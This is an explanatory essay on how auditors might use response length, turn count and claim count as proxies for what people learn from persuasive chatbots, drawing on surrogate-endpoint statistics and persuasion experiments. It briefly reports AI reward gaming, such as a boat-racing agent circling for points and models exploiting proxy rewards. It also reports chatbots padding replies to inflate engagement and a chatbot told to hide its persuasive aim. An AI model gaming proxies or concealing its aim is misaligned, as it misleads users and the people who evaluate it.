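# Response length and turn count as measures of what people learn from persuasive chatbots

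## What auditors can count and what they want to know

A persuasive chatbot is a program that converses with people in writing and that someone has instructed or trained to change what they think or do. Most now run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Their owners use them to win votes, sell goods or talk people out of false beliefs. A *persuasive deployment* is any chatbot in real use that is meant to change what people think or do, or that does so unintentionally. An *audit* is an examination of a chatbot's behaviour and effects by someone, inside or outside the company, who must report on them.

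Conversation logs are a natural place for an auditor to start because words, turns and minutes are easy to count. Such a count becomes an *engagement proxy* when auditors use it in place of an outcome that is harder to measure, usually what the user learned.

The spring 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, which the liberal candidate Chris Taylor won by a wide margin, makes a good test case. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group Defend Our Courts and the software company Convos built a virtual assistant to help Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million voters the group had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, a little under 1%. The assistant drew only on material from Defend Our Courts, whose cofounder Joe Bachman said the aim was to give voters the information they need, "to educate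 them".

Suppose an auditor receives the log of those conversations and has to say whether the voters came away informed, came away misled, or merely kept talking. The auditor could compute the average number of turns and words in an afternoon, but those averages wouldn't answer the question. In eight turns, one voter might have learned true things about Taylor's record, another might have teased the bot, and a third might have picked up a one-sided or false account of the opponent. The election result wouldn't answer it either, because the margin was wide and few of the recipients ever wrote back.

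The firms that sell these systems tend to describe success by the number and length of conversations. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political says the firm sent two and a half million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations that year, and that some people talk to its agent "for hours". About 5–10% of people respond, and 10–20% of those go on to ten texts or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 30,000 conversations is only about 1% of the messages. Perhaps each person got several messages, or the firm doesn't count a single reply as a conversation. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a member of the startup's team speaks of "longer, more meaningful conversations", which seems to assume that longer conversations are more meaningful.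 By October 2026, a growing number of midterm campaigns were texting voters this way, sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

### From words written to actions taken

Several steps lie between a chatbot's reply and a vote or a purchase. The user reads some of the reply and remembers some of its claims. The user may then change an opinion and may act on it. Something can get lost at every step. Later steps also don't always depend on earlier ones, since a person can keep a new opinion after forgetting every fact that prompted it.

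| Link in the chain | Visible in the log? | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | Yes | A word count, or a count of claims by a person or a model |
| Words read | Partly | Scrolling and time on the page, where the app records them |
| Claims remembered | No | A quiz, ideally both before and after |
| Opinions changed | Rarely, when users volunteer it | A survey, with a control group |
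| Actions taken | Only if the action happens inside the app | Purchase, turnout or other records, with a control group |

Logs are more likely to overstate reading than any other step. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes a shopping assistant, reports a "full-read rate", the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end of the response. It pairs this with the average time spent on the page, to separate careful reading from fast scrolling. Together these are about the best passive evidence of reading, but they can't distinguish a careful reader from someone who scrolled to the last line and put the phone down. A text-message campaign has less evidence, since a reply proves only that the recipient saw part of the message, perhaps just the last sentence.

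Measuring opinions requires a survey. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) asked British adults how far they agreed with political statements before and after a conversation with a chatbot. The paper defines the *persuasive effect* as the difference, in percentage points, between the average opinion afterwards of people who had the persuasive conversation and that of a control group who did not. The control group matters because opinions drift, and people answer the same question a little differently the second time. This design can relate what the chatbot wrote to what people believed afterwards without measuring what they remembered.

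*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) points out that most studies of persuasive chatbots treat persuasion as a short-term change of attitude in a survey. It argues for a wider definition that includes behaviour and lasting changes in belief. An auditor would want to measure these too, though doing so takes more resources at every step.

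### The basic measures, in one short conversation

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a conversation in which a chatbot argues for public transport. The chatbot opens with a 38-word invitation that contains no checkable claims. The user asks to hear something new. The chatbot's 48-word reply includes the claim that the average commuter saves over $10,000 a year by not driving. The user is impressed and talks about buying a laptop and a phone. The chatbot's next reply is 60 words long and includes the claim that public transport cuts a person's transport emissions by 50%.

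*Response length* is the number of words in one chatbot reply, here 48 and then 60. A *turn* is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. This excerpt has two turns, and the opening invitation is not part of either. *Total words* is the number of words the chatbot wrote, here 146. A *fact-checkable claim* is a statement that could be looked up and found true or false, and the *claim count* is the number of these in the whole conversation, here two. Dividing the claim count by total words and multiplying by 100 gives 1.4 *claims per 100 words*, a rough measure of how padded the text is.

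Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of claims "information density", although they don't divide it by anything, so ten claims in 200 words and ten claims in 2,000 words have the same "density". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses "claim density" in much the same way, for averages of about 37 claims per conversation from an unconstrained AI and about 12 from a constrained one. Counting claims takes more judgement than counting words, but it still requires only the log, and a model can do most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

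*Information transfer* is what a user knows after a conversation but did not know before it, as measured by a test. If the commuter in the example did not know the savings figure beforehand and picks it out of a list the next day, one item has been transferred. Alavi and colleagues gave participants a multiple-choice quiz 24 hours after the session. Five questions covered facts from the conversation. Two covered facts that had never come up, for which the correct answer was "I have not seen this information before". This option discourages guessing and looking things up. Before the session, they asked participants how confident they felt in their knowledge but did not quiz them. One person's score may therefore include things they already knew, so the evidence of transfer has to come from comparing groups.

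*Perceived learning* is how much users say they learned. Alavi and colleagues asked users to rate it from 1 to 5 right after the session. The user who found the savings figure shocking might well give a 5 and still choose the wrong figure the next day.

According to the fact sheet behind the study, switching to public transport can reduce emissions "by up to 50%", but the chatbot left out "up to". The omission doesn't change the claim count, and a user who remembered the stronger version would get full marks on a quiz written from the transcript. To separate informed users from misled ones, an auditor needs an answer key checked against the facts, which takes more work than checking it against the log.

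### Why the counts are popular

Counting words and turns is easy because the operator has already stored the conversations, and a script can process a million of them overnight. A quiz on what users learned requires them to agree to take it, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. It also interrupts their use of the product, which few operators will welcome.

Operators often have these counts already. In June 2026, Meta (2026) announced a wider release of Business Agent, a chatbot that answers a company's customers and can close sales. A month later, Meta gave businesses three metrics for it, according to Social Media Today. "AI conversations" is the number of conversations the agent handled, and a conversation that resumes after 24 hours of silence counts as a new one. "Contact with intent to buy" is the number of accounts that indicated they were ready to purchase. "Containment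 rate" is the percentage of conversations the agent handled without passing them to a human.

These are sensible things for a shopkeeper to know, but they cover only the two ends of the chain. An auditor also needs to know what customers learned about the product and whether it was true. A customer who believed a wrong answer and left content would presumably count as contained.

People can read more into a count than it measures. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about sports data, compares an old version in July with a new one in October. The share of sessions with at least three user questions rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, which the paper treats as greater "conversation depth" and lists among the improvements. The rise may be an improvement, but users also ask a third question when the first two answers were poor, and the different sports calendars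 in July and October could also affect how many questions they ask.

Other researchers are more careful. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of chatbots that teach mindfulness skills, participants sent an average of 118 messages to one chatbot and 46 to another over thirty days. The paper states that these figures describe how people used the two formats and that the researchers did not interpret them as measures of clinical response. Hackenburg and colleagues fall in between. Their participants could leave after two turns with full pay but stayed for seven on average, which the researchers take to imply that people found the discussion engaging. That seems fair, but it only concerns willingness to continue and doesn't show what anyone learned.

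### Whether more turns are good or bad

Engineers used to want dialogues to take as few turns as possible. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems such as telephone lines for train times, lists the number of turns and the elapsed time among the behaviours "that should be minimized". In its example, two systems handle a request for an evening train from Turin to Milan, and both find the same 8 p.m. train. The first confirms each detail with a separate yes-or-no question and needs 23 utterances. The second includes each confirmation in its next question and needs 10.

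PARADISE can treat length as a cost because it measures the information separately. The evaluator first writes down what has to change hands: the two cities and the part of the day, which the system must get from the caller, and the departure time, which the caller must get from the system. Success is then a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the proportion of items that came across correctly, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 when everything matches and 0 when the match is no better than luck. The overall score subtracts the costs:

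Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is a quantity the system should keep low, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. N puts all the quantities on a common scale by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its mean. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression that predicts how satisfied users say they are.

Because of that last step, a score built to predict satisfaction can favour the system that gets less information across. In the paper's worked example, the slower system conveys more (an average kappa of 0.83 against 0.66) but scores lower overall, at −0.44 against 0.44, because repairs weigh so heavily on satisfaction. The gap between the overall scores isn't statistically significant, and the data are invented, so the example doesn't support conclusions about real systems.

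Real data show a similar pattern. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied PARADISE to conversations in which programmers asked an AI assistant whether a medical records system met privacy and security requirements. Longer replies were associated with lower satisfaction (a standardised weight of −0.583), while the assistant's accuracy did not predict satisfaction. Participants rated its answers above 3 out of 4 on average, but agreement with expert answers ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect. The exact weights deserve little trust because the study had 32 conversations and 21 candidate predictors, but the evidence for a gap between ratings and accuracy is stronger.

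By contrast, makers of companion chatbots treat longer conversations as better. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) proposes conversation-turns per session as the success metric for social chatbots and expects such a system to reach ten or more. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), on the companion app Chai, also uses average conversation length. It says that companies often want retention, meaning users who come back days later, but that retention is slow and expensive to measure. Turn count was therefore already a proxy for retention before anyone used it as a proxy for learning.

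Turn count is an imperfect measure of engagement too. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) notes that adding practical skills often lowers the number of turns in the short term, because users get things done faster. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), which evaluates conversational bots on Amazon's Alexa, notes that a bot that misunderstands people can collect extra turns while they rephrase, although a random sample of conversations suggested that the effect was negligible in that study. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the users who had the longest sessions with Microsoft's chatbot Zo had fewer sessions, so auditors would identify different users as the most engaged depending on whether they ranked them by session length or by number of sessions.

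A persuasive chatbot can resemble the timetable line or the companion, sometimes both in one log. A voter who wants to know a candidate's position on school funding is best served by one accurate turn, while one who enjoys the chat may stay for thirty. Others stay to argue. Wardle and colleagues read transcripts of a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories and found that resistance was central among those most invested in the theory. Some told the chatbot that it was naive, and every such objection adds a turn.

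### What the count has to stand in for

The question of whether turn count or response length "measures information transfer" is therefore too vague to answer. The auditor has to specify which outcome the count stands in for, because a count might track enjoyment well, opinions somewhat and memory not at all. Even a strong correlation with the right outcome may not be enough, because a stand-in has to meet further statistical conditions.

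The result also depends on whether auditors compare users or chatbots. Talkative users could learn more than quiet users of the same chatbot even if people learn no more from a chatbot that writes longer replies than from a terse one. People choose how long to talk, and curious people probably both talk longer and remember more. In a before-and-after comparison like the one in *Sports Agent*, the users and the season may also have changed along with the software.

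In an old log that nobody optimised, turn count may carry some information about interest. It carries less once a vendor sells long conversations or a developer trains on them, because a chatbot can easily get more turns by, for example, ending every reply with a question, as the public transport chatbot did. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues similarly warn that an assistant optimised against their own formula would be no more accurate, and that its wrong answers would be more convincing.

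## When one measure can stand in for another

Medical researchers often measure a stand-in, called a *surrogate endpoint*, for the outcome they care about. A trial of a blood pressure drug should ideally count strokes and deaths, but these take years to accumulate, so many trials measure blood pressure instead. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–78% of trials use a surrogate endpoint as their main outcome, depending on the disease and how the term is defined.

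A surrogate can correlate with the true outcome and still mislead. Ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of abnormal heart rhythm, are associated with death from heart disease, and a drug was approved because it reduced them. Later trials found that the drug significantly raised the risk of cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate, and improvement in that surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse.

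*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compares ratings of a sales dialogue's quality to surrogate endpoints in medicine, and the sale to the patient's outcome. It reports that good dialogues don't necessarily lead to sales. Those ratings at least depend on the content of the chatbot's messages, which a word count doesn't measure.

### The Prentice criterion

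The best-known test for a surrogate comes from the statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A measure qualifies if a test for a difference between treatments on that measure is also a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. In practice this comes down to two conditions. The main one, in simplified notation, is:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Y is the outcome the auditor cares about, such as a quiz score. S is the stand-in, such as total words, and T is the treatment, here the chatbot the person used. S must meet two conditions to stand in for Y. First, once the auditor knows S, also knowing T should not improve the prediction of Y. Second, S must help predict Y. Without the second condition, a coin toss would qualify as a stand-in whenever two chatbots taught equally well.

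Suppose one chatbot conveys five facts about a candidate in 300 words, and another takes 900 words to convey the same five. If people remember a fact equally well from either chatbot, everyone who reads to the end learns the same amount. An auditor who compared average total words would wrongly conclude that the wordier chatbot teaches more.

The formula reveals the problem among people who leave early. After 180 words, a user of the terse chatbot has read three facts and a user of the padded one has read one. Total words fail because these users have different expected quiz scores despite reading the same number of words. Claim count passes because a user who has read three facts should get the same score whichever chatbot supplied them. Claim count would also fail if padding affected memory, for instance because people skim the longer replies.

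If nobody leaves early, every total is either 300 or 900 words, so the total identifies which chatbot the person used, and the formula holds trivially. In this example, total words still fail the other condition because scores are the same at both lengths. But if padding had lowered the scores, total words would have met both conditions only because they identify the chatbot, and the auditor would have learned nothing about how a third chatbot's length relates to its teaching.

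Prentice treats a surrogate as valid only for the particular treatments being compared. Blood pressure may work for comparing blood pressure drugs but probably won't for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories may work for comparing educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but not for comparing preventive drugs, which could lower the risk without changing how much anyone smokes. Similarly, total words might work for comparing two chatbots that differ only in how many facts they include. The measure stops working if one chatbot also pads its replies, explains things more clearly or gets more of its facts wrong, because the difference in word count then no longer reflects the difference in what people learn.

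Few measures could meet this standard exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and "probably unrealistic", and *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that it may have made researchers too pessimistic about surrogates. An auditor can reasonably be more lenient and ask how much knowing which chatbot people used still helps predict what they learned once the count is known. If it helps little, the count may be good enough for rough screening.

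*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) gives a newer version of the condition that also accounts for what researchers recorded about people before treatment. This would help an auditor who quizzes users beforehand, because people who already know a subject may talk for longer and would score higher anyway. When the condition holds, the surrogate can also help fill in missing outcomes in audits that test only a sample of users.

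### Averages and individuals

The Prentice criterion describes populations. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example in which a surrogate meets the criterion and still misleads about individuals. A simple correlation can also differ completely between groups and individuals.

The classic demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census. Across nine regions, the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of −0.619, so regions with a higher share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals the correlation was +0.118, so immigrants were more likely than others to be illiterate. Both figures are correct, and they have opposite signs because immigrants tended to live in regions where illiteracy was low.

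In chatbot experiments, the groups are usually conditions, meaning sets of people who talked to different models or to the same model with different instructions. The relationship between claim count and persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues report is one between condition averages. How much it reveals about a single user depends on how much of the variation in opinion lies between conditions. Robinson's formula, rearranged, gives the answer:

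r = η_S · η_Y · r_between + √(1 − η_S²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_within

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, r_between is the correlation across condition averages, and r_within is the average correlation within a condition. The proxy S and the outcome Y each have an η (eta), which is the standard deviation of the condition averages divided by the standard deviation across all individuals.

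Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points between condition averages and 20 points between people within a condition. Then η_Y is 3 / √(3² + 20²), or about 0.15. Suppose also that the proxy predicts the condition averages perfectly but none of the differences within a condition. The individual correlation is then at most 0.15, and reaches that only if everyone in a condition has the same value of the proxy. If half of the proxy's variance lies within conditions, the correlation is about 0.10.

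These numbers are realistic. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a persuasion experiment in which the average opinion in three groups moved by 12.6, 13.1 and 6.3 points on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation of those averages is about 3. Within groups, people differed by about 19 points even after the researchers allowed for their starting opinions. A count that ranked the three groups perfectly would therefore be very little help in identifying which users had changed their minds.

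A measure can also track learning among users of the same chatbot but fail to track it between chatbots. With either of the two imaginary chatbots, users who read more words also see more facts, so total words track learning well. But users of one chatbot read three times as many words on average as users of the other and learn the same amount.

Effects can also differ between groups of users, such as older voters or people who dislike the candidate. *PROXIMA* (2026) examined whether early engagement can stand in for later outcomes in A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. In 80 simulated tests built from advertising and video recommendation data, the early measures pointed in the right direction more than 96% of the time for both types of data. But the paper's measure of how fragile they were within particular groups of users was 13% for advertising and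 68% for video recommendations. An operator could therefore pick the better version overall and still be wrong about its effect on a particular group.

### Why turn count is hard to interpret

Experimenters can randomise which chatbot a person talks to, but they usually let the user decide how long the conversation lasts. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist soon steers the conversation towards civility, while the troll answers with an insult and things escalate. The traits that made their conversations so different, despite the same assignment, probably also affect the opinions the researchers measure afterwards.

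Fresh and Shin separate several questions that researchers tend to treat as one, each with its own *estimand*, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. Random assignment can show the effect of getting one chatbot rather than another, but further assumptions are needed to show the effect of having one conversation rather than another, or more of some feature of it. For example, they are needed to show whether a voter would have learned more from eight turns than from four. Comparing people who chose eight turns with people who chose four mixes the effect of the extra turns with differences between the people. Measuring the total "dose" of a feature over the whole conversation doesn't remove this problem.

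Users can keep talking because they are interested, confused or want to argue. The chatbot also influences when they stop, so turn count is partly a result of the treatment.

Turn count can fail the Prentice criterion even when the chatbots teach equally well. Suppose curious people remember four facts after eight turns and bored people remember two, whichever chatbot they use. One chatbot ends every reply with a question, so curious and bored people reach eight turns in equal numbers, and the average score at eight turns is three. The other doesn't, so only curious people get that far, and the average is four. Among people with the same turn count, which chatbot they used still predicts their score, so the criterion fails. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) makes the general point that the criterion can fail even when the treatment works only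 through the surrogate, if something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

Meeting the criterion wouldn't settle the causal question either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that comparing people who happen to have the same value of a surrogate is not equivalent to controlling the surrogate in an experiment.

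Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is a real example. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. They instructed it to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim of persuading. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and the third saw the label and the chatbot's aim and instructions. The server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to them. Everyone had to complete two rounds and could continue to six.

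The label alone made practically no difference. Disclosing the aim cut the average change of opinion from 12.6 points to 6.3, yet people in that group talked for longer:

| | No disclosure | Aim and instructions disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per participant | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Average change of opinion | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |

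An auditor who used turns or claim count to measure persuasion would have wrongly concluded that the disclosure made the chatbot slightly more persuasive. The extra messages can't plausibly explain the drop in persuasion, because each would have to have reduced it by about 16 points, more than the whole conversation's effect without the disclosure. Some of the extra messages were probably objections, since 15.5% of people who knew the aim used phrases such as "not convinced" or "I doubt", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure.

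Rauchfleisch and Jungherr attribute the difference in turns to engagement rather than to the chatbot's behaviour, because participants decided how long to continue. This seems right, and the length of the chatbot's messages didn't differ reliably between groups. The study didn't test knowledge, so people who knew the aim may have learned just as many facts but been more reluctant to act on them. Participants were also paid and had to stay for two rounds. In a real campaign, the same disclosure might make people leave at once, and turn count would then fall along with persuasion.

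Turns and persuasion also moved in opposite directions in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which tested a chatbot that adapted to users' physiological signals without telling them. Conversations with this chatbot had 0.77 fewer turns on average, but participants rated it as more persuasive. Its replies were about as long but contained fewer questions. The paper leaves open whether this change in style contributed to the higher ratings.

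For a better design, Fresh and Shin recommend randomising something closer to the thing of interest, such as the chatbot's next message at a chosen point. An auditor interested in turns could randomly end some conversations after three turns and others after eight, though this may stop a person from asking the one thing they wanted to know.

Researchers can also randomise something that encourages longer conversations and use it as an *instrument*, a nudge that changes turn count without setting it exactly. The nudge must affect the outcome only through turn count. Fresh and Shin doubt that this usually holds, since one change to a chatbot can alter its opening message, its tone and the number of turns together. The nudge must also push everyone in the same direction, but a chatbot that asks more questions might keep some people talking and make others leave.

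### Goodhart's law

Even a good proxy can get worse once people start to select for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's familiar version of the idea, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

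Selecting for a proxy favours whatever raises it most easily. A chatbot can lengthen a conversation by supplying another relevant fact or by restating the last one, and restating is easier. The Wisconsin election assistant, for example, could draw only on its sponsor's material, so rewarding it for length would eventually have forced it to repeat itself.

Suppose each fact takes 60 words and the number of facts per conversation has a standard deviation of 2, so the words spent on facts have a standard deviation of 120. Padding varies independently, with a standard deviation of 50 words. The correlation between total words and facts is then 120 / √(120² + 50²), or 0.92, so total words are a good guide to the number of facts. Now suppose a vendor starts choosing prompts by total words, and the standard deviation of padding rises to 300 words. The correlation falls to 0.37, although the chatbot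 conveys the same facts as before. If the padding also crowded out facts, the correlation could become negative.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimising a proxy that omits something important can sacrifice a great deal of what was omitted for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the standard example, an AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. A little optimisation may do no harm, but according to *CHASE* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that continued optimisation against a learned score could eventually reduce performance on a separate, more trusted score.

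Developers can select for engagement without training a model on it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a conversational AI product whose developers use an engagement proxy, based partly on whether users return within six hours, to decide which new versions get a live experiment. The paper states that engagement doesn't measure whether an interaction was good for the user. It also warns that developers using the proxy can discard a version that would have helped people. Nobody would find out, because that version would never reach a live experiment.

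In Prentice's terms, an optimised chatbot is a new treatment, so a proxy that worked for the old one needs to be validated again. One way to check is to keep measuring the proxy's correlation with the outcome it stands in for. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on training legal AI models, computes the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window. It stays near 1 while the proxy is sound and falls towards zero or below once the model learns to exploit the proxy. An auditor could similarly measure the correlation between turn counts and quiz scores after each major release.

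### Three questions for any finding

Three questions help to establish what any finding about length, turns and learning can support:

- At what level does it hold? A correlation across chatbots doesn't show which users learned something, and a correlation across users doesn't show which chatbot teaches better.
- Did researchers randomise the length or number of turns, or did users choose it? If users chose, the finding may reflect who stays in a conversation.
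- Does the evidence come from before or after someone optimised for the count? A correlation in an old log may have disappeared in the current product.

The halved effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is a difference between group averages. The researchers randomised the disclosure, but participants chose how many turns to take beyond the required two. The chatbot used the most persuasive information-based prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A chatbot tuned to keep people talking instead might show a different relationship between turns and opinions.

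## Longer replies, more claims and larger changes of opinion

The best evidence for using length as a proxy comes from experiments in which chatbots that wrote more also changed opinions more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their prompt from the largest set, three online experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. These had 42,357 participants, or 76,977 if people who took part more than once are counted each time. Participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

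### Claims and persuasion across eight prompts

In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as it could. Others included telling stories, drawing the person out before arguing, and connecting the issue to the person's moral values. The *information prompt*, an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence, worked best, with a persuasive effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Drawing people out and appealing to their values both did worse than the basic instruction.

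To find out whether facts explained the difference, the researchers had GPT-4o list the fact-checkable claims in all 668,823 of the chatbots' messages. It found 466,769 claims, or about 0.7 per message and 5.6 per conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also listed and rated the claims in 198 messages by hand. Their accuracy ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84, and their claim counts correlated slightly more strongly.

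That check is a little less reassuring than it looks because the researchers picked messages spread evenly from zero to ten claims. Such a wide spread makes the correlation higher than it would be in a random sample, where the average message has less than one claim. All 198 messages also came from a single version of GPT-4o. The counts are probably good enough for comparing averages over thousands of conversations, but an auditor shouldn't put much weight on the count for any one conversation.

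For each prompt, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims with the average opinion afterwards. They first reported a correlation of 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The published version gives 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The interval is so wide because there were only eight prompts, each tried in four rounds of conversations. It is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

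The slope, which measures how steeply persuasion rises with the number of claims, is much more certain than the correlation, which measures how closely the prompts follow that trend. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers estimated the slope and the correlation in separate models.

Other comparisons in the study also link more claims to greater persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was most persuasive with the information prompt, when it made more than 25 claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Claim count accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training and prompt, and for 75% among models that had gone through their developers' own training.

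One result is weaker evidence that information drives persuasion than Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open models such as Llama, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15. Both increases are in the expected direction, but at 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 more claims would account for only about a third of a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better arguments rather than more of them.

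The prompts also changed other things besides the number of claims. A chatbot that tells stories differs in tone and structure from one that cites statistics. So the study is good evidence that claim count correlates with persuasion across prompts, but weaker evidence that adding claims to a given chatbot's replies would make it more persuasive.

### A conversation against a 200-word message

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word argument instead of talking to a chatbot. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 more. The researchers describe the conversations as 41% and 52% more persuasive. The 41% figure is hard to reproduce, since 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1.

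Conversations may have persuaded people more than the fixed message because a chatbot can answer objections, but participants who had conversations also got more to read. Even at 60 words per reply, the seven replies in an average conversation add up to twice the length of the message. Conversations probably contained more claims too, and they kept people thinking about the issue for nine minutes on average.

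At the previous comparison's slope of 0.30 points per claim, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the message to explain a gap of 2.94 points. The average conversation in the study had only 5.6 claims in total, although that average includes much weaker models than GPT-4o. This suggests that interaction, and not just the number of claims, contributed to the gap. The estimate is rough because a slope measured across prompts may not apply to a comparison between a conversation and a fixed text.

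Whatever advantage the extra text and interaction gave the conversation was also short-lived. A month later, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen to 3.17 points and that of the message to 3.00.

Conversation had a smaller advantage in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) than in the political experiments. The researchers recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, asked them to explain why, and had a chatbot argue against the theory. Some participants had a full dialogue, and others got a single message tailored to their belief. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%, compared with about two-thirds for the 200-word political messages.

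Tailoring may explain some of that difference, because a message that addresses the reasons a person has just given already does part of what a conversation does. A cleaner test would give readers a fixed text with as many words and claims as the conversation, but neither study did this.

### Capping length and speed

A later set of experiments changed the amount of text more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared chatbots with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The chatbots were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. A debater's average message had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

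The researchers suspected that this was the source of the advantage, so they ran 1,396 conversations with a *constrained* chatbot that had to write as briefly and as slowly as a debater. Making it slow was easy, since the software could hold each reply back for about 92 seconds. Making it brief was harder because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

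next target = (E − p · M) / (1 − p)

E is the target average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If a model has averaged 70 words halfway through and E is 51, the formula gives a length of 32 words for the remaining conversations. The final average was 55 words, close to the target.

The total word counts in the table are the average number of turns multiplied by the average response length, so they and the claims per 100 words are approximate.

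| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 294 words | 55 words |
| Delay before each reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Total words | About 1,900 | About 350 |
| Claim count | About 37 | About 12 |
| Claims per 100 words | About 1.9 | About 3.4 |
| Persuasive effect | About 13.9 points | About 9.7 points |

The constraint reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5) and eliminated its lead over the best human group. People talked to both chatbots for the same number of turns, so an auditor would have seen a difference between them in response length but not in turn count.

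The constrained chatbot made almost twice as many claims per 100 words, but it made fewer claims in total and was less persuasive. Claims per 100 words would therefore have been a misleading measure of persuasiveness, since a dense text does not always persuade better than a padded one.

The number of claims was also more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words when the researchers put both into the same model. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings were consistent with this. The constraint lowered their ratings of the chatbot's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100 each, but lowered enjoyment and the sense of being understood by only 6 or 7.

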